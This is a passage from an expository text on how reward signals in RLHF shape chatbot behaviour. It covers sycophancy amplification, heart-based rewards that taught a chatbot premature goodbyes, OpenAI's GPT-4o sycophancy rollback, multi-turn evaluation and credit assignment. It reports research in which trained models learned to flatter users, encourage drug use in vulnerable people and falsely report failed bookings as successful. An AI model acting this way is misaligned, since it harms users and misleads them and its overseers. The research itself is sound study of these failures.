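Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. If all replies that agree with a false belief have one score, and all replies that correct it have another, then

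new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference gives a score difference of about 0.4, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 for each unit of β. With the raters' preference fixed at 60%, the model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 46% at β = 3, and 65% at β = 5.

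Variation in real scores within each group complicates the prediction. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if correcting replies score better on average. But if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such score gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every configuration tested.

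They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with the user, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its starting level. In the example, the penalty would be about 0.4. But the developer would need to know which beliefs are false, which is easier to judge for a claim about the climate than for Ruth's view of her friend.

### Hearts as a reward

So far the judges have mostly been people asked to compare replies, but a deployed assistant also gets reactions from its users, who know things an outside rater doesn't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise replies with and without access to the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, AI judges frequently preferred the other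 one.

Turning such feedback into better training is harder. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used what users wrote in their follow-up messages as a training signal. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Han and colleagues used a much simpler signal, the heart that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to a reply. Users add one to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, clearly positive or negative, and related to lasting satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart went with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for a thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for a thumbs-down.

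This is weak evidence that hearts measure lasting satisfaction. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like a product may both give hearts and stay, even if the hearted replies didn't cause them to stay. If hearted replies did have that effect, raising their frequency from 0.1% to 0.128% of all replies, the largest increase the researchers achieved, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Staying is also only a rough sign that the chatbot has done someone good.

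The reward model learned from a million conversations. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The researchers increased the share of hearted replies in this set to 10%. Given one reply of each kind, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Its average score also predicted the popularity of whole chatbots. Across ten versions, that average correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a language model learns to maximize it.

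Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
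| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts. The middle version's 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

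The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Ruth's conversations would count as relationship support. The researchers also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

The most visible side effect of training on hearts was that the chatbot learned to say goodbye before users had finished, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times, and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

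The goodbyes come from a mismatch between the unit people judge and the unit training rewards. A person who adds a heart to a farewell may be thanking the assistant for the whole conversation, but the heart is attached to the last reply, so training credits that reply. The reward model's input included the earlier turns, but the heart didn't indicate which of them the person appreciated.

Still, the goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. Per million replies, the most heavily trained version produced about 20,800 more goodbyes than the baseline and 280 more hearts. If goodbyes still received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280. Most of the gain probably came from the change in tone, which is harder to call a fault because some users like a warmer assistant and are no worse off for it.

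The losses of helpfulness are moderate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the middle version's drop in score means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply in about 52% of comparisons. For the other version, whose score drops by 0.25, the figure is about 56%. Han and colleagues report the losses as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. All of these figures rest on a reward model's predictions of what annotators would prefer.

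### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the service. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

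OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail about training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably made matters worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

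Before release, automated evaluations looked good, including those of the model's behavior, and a small group of users in a live trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long periods talking with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy either, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update.

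The live trial was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judges such trials by these ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well on the ratings and probably on the side-by-side preferences. Only the expert testers had the job of judging whether the model's behavior was right, apart from whether they enjoyed it.

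OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment in which each change "may have played a part", and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The episode is therefore good evidence that users' approval failed to reveal the problem, but weaker evidence that training on their ratings caused it. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

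Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over behavior problems, including personality, even when live trials looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also planned to change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not explain in either account how it would measure this.

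### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Six months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had warned about rewards of this kind. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, in four kinds of conversation:

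- a person tells a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use;
- a person asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the person seeing the error;
- a person asks whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a person asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in most of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use, to report failed bookings as successful, to leave out the risks of harmful choices, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family learned similar behavior.

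In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for the therapy conversations because many people would value a hard truth, so they made only some users susceptible to giving a thumbs-up when the model encouraged something harmful. With 2% of users susceptible, the model still learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using background information in the conversation. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that cue.

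Paid raters who compare replies to other people's messages are harder for a model to target, because it generally has no information about who will judge it. This protection is weaker when raters play the user themselves, as in the data collection by Bai and colleagues.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. Second, they used a stronger AI model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often reduced harmful behavior but did not reliably prevent it. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline examples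 that the filter had classified as harmless. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed most of the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. A test of general questions rarely includes the kind of user the model has learned to treat differently.

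These experiments separate two problems that look alike in a count of thumbs-up ratings. Encouragement to return to drug use is plainly harmful, and almost any outsider could tell from the one reply, so the unit is adequate but the judge is wrong. A false report of a successful booking reads exactly like a true one, so no reader could catch it without the tool's error message. The CUDA example has the same problem, except that here the assistant itself tells the user the outcome.

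No real person took part in the experiments, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. They describe their setup for first-time harmful choices as unrealistic, because those users always had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly. The experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users give it or how often.

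### Can other rewards contain the damage?

Developers can reasonably answer that they don't have to train on users' reactions alone. They can combine those reactions with expert judgments of helpfulness and a separate reward for safety, give the reactions a small weight, and watch for side effects. Han and colleagues did this and report that their combination of rewards was "able to largely maintain safety and helpfulness".

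Their numbers support part of that claim. Helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower weight, and the chatbot did not collapse into flattery or constant goodbyes. Safety held up less well. The reward model for hearts sometimes penalized proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to 12.8% with a heart weight of only 0.1. Tripling that weight brought no further rise, so the safety reward may have limited the damage.

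The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for the safety figures, so part of the 1.4-point rise may be chance. They also didn't train a version with the heart reward but without the safety reward, which would have shown how much difference the safety reward made.

The goodbyes show a different weakness: a premature farewell isn't unsafe, and the helpfulness reward didn't suppress it. The researchers trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did not score the same replies as the heart reward. They suggest counting the heart score only for replies that also score high on helpfulness. That would probably stop repeated farewells now that someone has noticed the problem. But the share of replies with "bye" had nearly tripled even in the middle version, which the researchers considered free of visible gaming.

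A later project at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward because they found signals from users noisy even after extensive filtering. They tried hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written comments and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but kept only the thumbs-up and continuation signals, to help select training examples.

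Annotators' judgments didn't protect the researchers from over-optimization either. On conversations from real users, their reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When the company released version 12, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the researchers also noticed a surge in emojis. They have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. They were able to catch the problem because they could compare results on two sets of conversations and had a live test that didn't depend on the reward model. But the live test measured engagement over seven days, so it couldn't detect a character that people enjoyed talking to but would have been better off without.

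Combining rewards works best when at least one of them penalizes the fault. A safety reward can counteract a bias against refusals, and an expert's comparison can penalize a needless farewell. In both of Meta's projects, though, every reward model scored one reply to a fixed history. When Ruth asks for help telling Tess that she needs a long break, an annotator could find the draft helpful, a safety check would find no violation, and Ruth might well add a heart. Changing the weights on those three judgments would not make the combined reward reflect what happens to the friendship.

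## What changes when the judgment covers a whole conversation?

Ruth's first message leaves out a lot, including whether Tess knew that the news about her job was a secret. One reply might draft a message to Tess at once, and another might ask Ruth what she had told Tess. A rater who compares the two sees a finished draft next to a question that hasn't helped anyone yet. If Ruth never asked Tess to keep quiet, the question was more useful than the draft, but the rater has to choose before Ruth says so in her next message.

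In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that language models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only the conversation so far. These raters may prefer a complete answer, even one that guesses what the user meant. For example, when a request contained the word "football", GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered, although some users would have meant another sport.

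### Comparing finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that the judge should see how the conversation ends. Only the full conversation shows whether the user got what they came for, and the value of a reply can change drastically depending on what follows it. Answering directly is usually right, but an assistant that knows too little may do better to ask a question. A rater can't tell which is better without reading the user's answer and what the assistant does with it. They also give the example of a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

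In their method, the model holds two conversations that start from the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one after both have ended. Nobody labels individual replies, so the algorithm has to estimate a value for each one. Leaving out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the value is

value of a reply = average, over the ways the conversation may continue, of P(finished conversation preferred to a rival conversation)

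The same model produces the rival conversation, starting again from the opening prompt. Suppose the assistant's conversations beat the rival 60% of the time when it first asks Ruth a question, and 45% of the time when it drafts a message at once. Training then makes the model more likely to start with the question and less likely to start with the draft. Shani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, repeating this step leads to a model that no other model would beat more than half the time, after accounting for the penalty.

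The experiment tested the idea on simulated lessons. One language model played a teacher with a topic to explain, and another played a student who preferred a particular way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work. The teacher didn't know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra, rather than people, compared pairs of complete lessons using written criteria, such as clear presentation and encouragement of questions. Smaller models then learned to predict its choices.

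For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on single turns, in two ways. In one, the judge read two alternative replies and chose the one with the better effect on the whole lesson. In the other, the simulation continued the lesson from each reply to its end, the judge evaluated the finished lessons, and the researchers used that verdict to label the two replies.

The effect of the unit is clearest when both methods use ordinary RLHF. With a 770-million-parameter teacher, Shani and colleagues found that training on whole lessons beat training on single replies in 54.8% of comparisons. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, it won 82%. Their new algorithm, which also does without the Bradley-Terry formula, won 72% with the smaller teacher and more than 90% with the larger one, but part of that extra margin comes from the algorithm rather than the unit.

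The teacher trained with whole-lesson RLHF also won 59% of comparisons against the teacher whose single-turn labels came from finished lessons. This is more surprising, since both had learned from judgments of complete lessons. The researchers' explanation is that a reply's value depends on how the model continues the lesson, so labels based on its old way of continuing become misleading as training changes the model.

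Not every comparison favored the longer unit. Single-turn RLHF won 84% of comparisons against the starting model, while whole-lesson RLHF won 79%. The models were small by 2024 standards. Gemini Ultra supplied both the training preferences and the main evaluation judgments, and the stated aim was to match its preferences rather than a person's.

In a second test, a model played a car dealer, and conversations that ended in a higher price were judged better. Training it on comparisons of finished conversations worked about as well as training it directly on the price. The model learned to serve the seller, so judging whole conversations still requires choosing the right judge.

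### Judging a reply by the turns that follow

Annotators can also label a single reply after seeing what follows it. In the "double-turn" method of Zhang and colleagues, an annotator receives several candidate replies, some direct answers and some questions. The annotator answers each question, reads the assistant's next reply, and then judges whether the exchange produced the right answer. Several annotators do this for the same request, because people can mean different things by the same words. The method ranks each reply by the share of annotators it satisfied, and in a tie it puts a direct answer above a question to discourage needless questions.

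Suppose three of five annotators mean soccer by "football" and two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies 60% of them. Asking which sport they mean could satisfy all five, but only if the assistant then answers correctly. If the answer that follows is wrong for two of the five, asking also scores 60%, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

Zhang and colleagues designed the method for people but tested it on simulated users. They used search queries for which human annotators had recorded one or more correct answers, and each simulated user expected one of these. They measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of expected answers the system gave with the share of its answers that were right. Across three base models, systems that always asked a question scored 32.8 to 36.5 after training on double-turn labels, compared with 28.3 to 30.9 after training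 with an existing reward model that had learned from judgments of single replies.

The two methods differ in more than the unit. The double-turn labels came from checking answers against known correct ones, whereas the reward model had learned general preferences from other data. Asking first also helped on unambiguous queries, where one base model scored 42.9 when it asked and 31.2 when it answered directly. The simulated user had the expected answer when it replied. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still include hints that a real person who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

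Deciding when to ask was harder. One version could choose between asking and answering, and its choices matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It did better at answering directly when the query was clear and its own answer was right (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. From the reply in question, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The reply's score is

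score of a reply = average, over simulated continuations, of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The task success score is based on a comparison of the final product with a reference solution. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement between 0 and 1. To limit computation, the simulation runs for only a few further turns, which ranged from one to three in the tests.

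Take a user who wants a short program but hasn't mentioned an important detail. With invented numbers and two continuations for each reply, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | What happens next | Success | Length penalty | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program at once | User notices a wrong assumption and has it corrected | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Writes the program at once | The wrong assumption stays in | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
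| Asks about the detail | User answers fully | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Asks about the detail | User answers in part, then adds the rest | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The direct reply averages 0.5, and the question averages 1.55. Without lookahead, the question would get no credit for task success because it contains no program.

In a similar case from their experiments, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply wrote it immediately but also stripped out punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about such choices first. A language model that judged helpfulness from the replies alone preferred the immediate answer. When the judgment also covered two or three simulated later turns, the reply that asked questions scored much higher.

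Wu, Galley and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. In simulated conversations, one trained version solved 16.5% of mathematics problems and its code passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 12.5% and 11.0% for the instructed model. The 18.5% average improvement they report is relative, so it corresponds to a few percentage points. Ratings of interactivity in document writing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, but the training reward had included a similar rating.

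The trained model also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model and 15% for GPT-4o. It answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90% before training.

The evidence from people is encouraging. Wu, Galley and colleagues had 201 paid participants each write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. Participants gave ratings every three turns, and between turns six and nine the trained model's ratings rose while the untrained model's fell. One participant complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the trained assistant asked for information they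 had already given.

Participants gave these ratings after training, so the study tests the resulting assistant. No human judgment of a whole conversation went into the reward. The task was also writing, where users can see the finished document before rating the help, whereas Ruth would have to rate a conversation about Tess before knowing how Tess responds.

### Losing track of a task

Some faults can be seen only across several turns, though seeing them doesn't require waiting for a distant outcome. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models usually solve and revealed them in pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the divided version, the simulated user mentions the melting in a later message, and an assistant that answers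 before then would say three hours.

The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance fell by 39% when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording of the information explains little of the loss.

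Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which they call unreliability, grew by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied far more from run to run.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" traces models' lower performance when a request is spread over several messages to replies that come too early. Models fill gaps with assumptions, offer a full solution, and keep relying on it even when new information contradicts it. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages. Reminders helped only partly. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received all the information in one message.

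Suppose an assistant confidently offers an early solution instead of asking a clarifying question, then later ignores the user's correction. A rater who reads only the first exchange may like the early solution. If the rater instead judges the last reply with its history, they can see that it ignores the correction, but a label on that reply does nothing directly to discourage the early guess. A judgment of the whole conversation at least covers both turns.

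Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a repeat of the tests in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. For some models, the loss on Python programming tasks was only 10% to 20%. In April 2026, the committee that gave the original work a conference award noted that the models it tested were dated but considered its conclusions still relevant, as Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*.

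The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same design for factual questions, with ten models that could search a collection of documents. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%. Part of the loss came from rewording the questions, which made the right documents harder to find. For some search methods, repeating the earlier messages nearly closed the gap.

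In programming, a reply can satisfy the latest request but damage earlier work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations with growing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost some behavior that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs. Someone who checked only the newly requested feature could approve every reply and still end up with a broken program.

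Tests with real follow-up questions also show a decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. The cause is less clear in these tests because follow-up questions may be harder. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the same task in both forms.

### Safeguards in long conversations

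OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) acknowledges that its protections for people in distress work best in short exchanges and are "less reliable in long interactions", where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might refer a suicidal user to a hotline early on, as it should, but much later in a long exchange give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company gave no figures for how often this happened.

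Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress, with its latest models staying over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, described a further update for risks that become clear only gradually. In long single conversations, it reported that safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and the two sets of tests may differ in difficulty, so these figures can't be combined into one trend.

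*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, November 2026), an outside study, tested a closely related weakness. The researchers wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs of depression included poor appetite, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people. The five signs appeared either all together in the last message or one at a time in every fifth message.

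The researchers developed the material with three mental health support workers, two of whom decided how strong a response each case needed, from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. Spreading out the signs changed the models' replies much more than it changed these two workers' expectations. Only one of them lowered an expectation, and only in one of nine scenarios.

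| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

A rater who saw only the last exchange would often miss this failure. The final message might ask about dinner and mention sleeping badly, and a recipe with a kind word would look like a decent reply. The earlier messages show what that reply left out. In this case, though, it matters more that the rater reads the whole conversation than that the judgment covers all of it, because someone who has read all 21 messages can still attach the judgment to the last reply.

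Peart and colleagues point out that they tested the models without the extra instructions, safety filters and memory that a finished product may have. Their user also followed a script, so a model that asked how the person was feeling got another message about the task. Only the last reply counted, so a model that raised the concern at the sixteenth turn and didn't repeat it could have received a low score. These choices probably affect the absolute figures more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, because both models faced the same script.

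### What the wider view costs

Two conversations soon differ in what the user wrote as well as in what the assistant wrote, whereas two replies to the same message differ only in the assistant's words. In one simulated conversation, Ruth might mention that Tess has apologized, and in another she might not. A judge who prefers the first may be rewarding the assistant for asking a good question or for a chance difference in the simulation.

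A small calculation shows how much luck can matter. Suppose that asking a question raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to 60%, and the judge compares one conversation of each kind. The conversation with the question ends better in 30% of such pairs and worse in 20%. In the remaining half, both end well or both end badly. Among the pairs with a clear winner, two in five therefore point the wrong way. Comparing many conversations averages out the luck, but someone has to hold and judge them all. (Finding the turn that deserves the credit is a further problem.)

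Simulated users make it practical to study whole conversations, but they are unusually cooperative. Laban and colleagues write that their simulated conversations are not representative of how people talk to AI. Their simulated user always supplied every necessary detail eventually and rarely strayed from the subject, so the researchers expect performance losses with real users to be larger. The Decoder reports that Laban expects steeper drops when users change their minds.

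A model trained on simulated users may learn what works only on the simulation. A participant in the CollabLLM study minded answering the same question twice, but a simulated user may not. The simulation also needs a goal. In CollabLLM, the goal was a particular program, article or solution, and the researchers could check the result against a reference. Ruth's friendship has no reference solution, and although a model playing Ruth could say that she feels better, it would have to invent Tess's side.

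A judgment of the whole conversation can also miss a bad turn if the conversation ends well. Suppose the assistant misreads Tess's answer as hostile, Ruth knows her friend well enough to ignore the misreading, and the conversation ends with a sensible plan. A judge who asks only whether the conversation helped would probably approve it, and training could then reinforce the misreading along with everything else the assistant did.

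Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *InterMT*, where people rated both the individual turns and the whole of conversations that mixed text and images. An assistant could produce plausible, high-scoring turns and still drift from what the user wanted, leaving out important steps, a problem that ratings of turns alone would have missed.

Chen and colleagues' results don't favor replacing judgments of single turns with judgments of whole conversations. Reward models trained directly on whole-conversation preferences often failed to reflect people's finer preferences about particular turns, and modeling the turns worked better. AI judges agreed with people on about 60% of judgments of single turns and on markedly fewer judgments of whole conversations. These judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and the images made the task harder, but the experiments on lessons and on CollabLLM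 also relied on language models as judges for their conversation-level rewards. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback has proved effective. Their own annotators rated each turn before rating the conversation, so a misreading in the second turn could receive a low mark even if the conversation ended well.

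## How does a verdict on a long stretch reach the words that earned it?

A rater's verdict on a reply becomes one number, given only after the last of several hundred tokens. Algorithms such as GRPO then give every token the same credit or blame. If the assistant misreads Tess's message in one sentence and gives sound advice in the other three, a good score makes the misreading more likely along with the advice.

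This works because training repeats it over many replies. Sound advice appears more often in replies that score well, and misreadings more often in replies that score badly, so the pushes on the words that matter add up and the others mostly cancel. But separating the two takes many replies. Suppose one sentence raises a reply's score by 0.2 on average, while scores vary between replies with a standard deviation of 1. Even with 200 replies that contain the sentence and 200 that don't, the difference between the two averages is only about twice its standard error.

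Working out which words earned a verdict is called credit assignment. Human marks on individual sentences or steps provide this information directly, but most preference data contains only verdicts on whole replies, so researchers have looked for ways to infer which parts earned them.

### Different sentence scores, same preference

Suppose a reward model scores one reply to Ruth 1.5 and another 0.5. The table shows three ways to divide the 1.5 among the first reply's sentences.

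| Sentence | Division A | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes sense that you're hurt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tess's answer sounds defensive | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wait a day before you write back | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| I can help you with a draft | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, all three divisions give about a 73% chance that a rater will prefer this reply, so they fit the rater's choice equally well. But the misreading lowers the reply's score in division A and is the highest-scoring sentence in division B.

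A reward model's score for a sentence depends on the text before it, so the same sentence can score differently in different replies. More comparisons therefore can't determine the score of each sentence, because another set of scores always fits them just as well. They could if each sentence had the same score wherever it appeared. Comparing the reply with one that lacked only the misreading would then show the misreading's score.

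To see why, let F be any number that depends only on the text so far. Call it F₀ for the prompt alone, F₁ after the first sentence, and so on. Now change the sentence scores s₁ to s₄ as follows:

new s₁ = s₁ + F₁ − F₀
new s₂ = s₂ + F₂ − F₁
new s₃ = s₃ + F₃ − F₂
new s₄ = s₄ + F₄ − F₃

F₁, F₂ and F₃ cancel in the sum, so the total changes only by F₄ − F₀. If F is zero for every bare prompt and every finished reply, no total changes, and no number of comparisons between whole replies can distinguish the new scores from the old ones. In the example, setting F₀ through F₄ to 0, −0.2, 1.7, 0.3 and 0 turns division A into division B.

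The ambiguity does no harm if the algorithm credits each sentence with its own score plus the scores of all later sentences. From the third sentence onward, for example, the added terms sum to −F₂, which depends only on the first two sentences. Every candidate for the third sentence therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The ambiguity matters if the algorithm credits a sentence with its own score alone, or if a developer reads the scores to find the fault.

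Robotics has the same problem. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated vehicle's routes. They note that such comparisons "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function", so they penalize large step rewards and abrupt changes between steps. In Ruth's example, both penalties would favor giving each sentence 0.375. The penalties produce a definite answer, but it doesn't reflect anything the rater noticed. They also collected reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance". Reasons add information, but here they applied to the whole clip and didn't identify where the vehicle kept its distance.

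Comparing alternatives written from the same point gives another kind of evidence. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines credit as the difference between the average result when the model continues from a given point with the words it used and the average when it continues from that point with a specified alternative. Sampling both continuations many times gives an unbiased estimate of this difference, as long as the developer can restore everything that affects the result.

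Under this definition, a sentence has no single correct score. "Tess's answer sounds defensive" may get negative credit compared with "Tess's answer is brief" and positive credit compared with an insult. The credit also depends on who writes the rest of the reply, since a skilled writer might correct the misreading two sentences later.

### Estimating the score before the reply is finished

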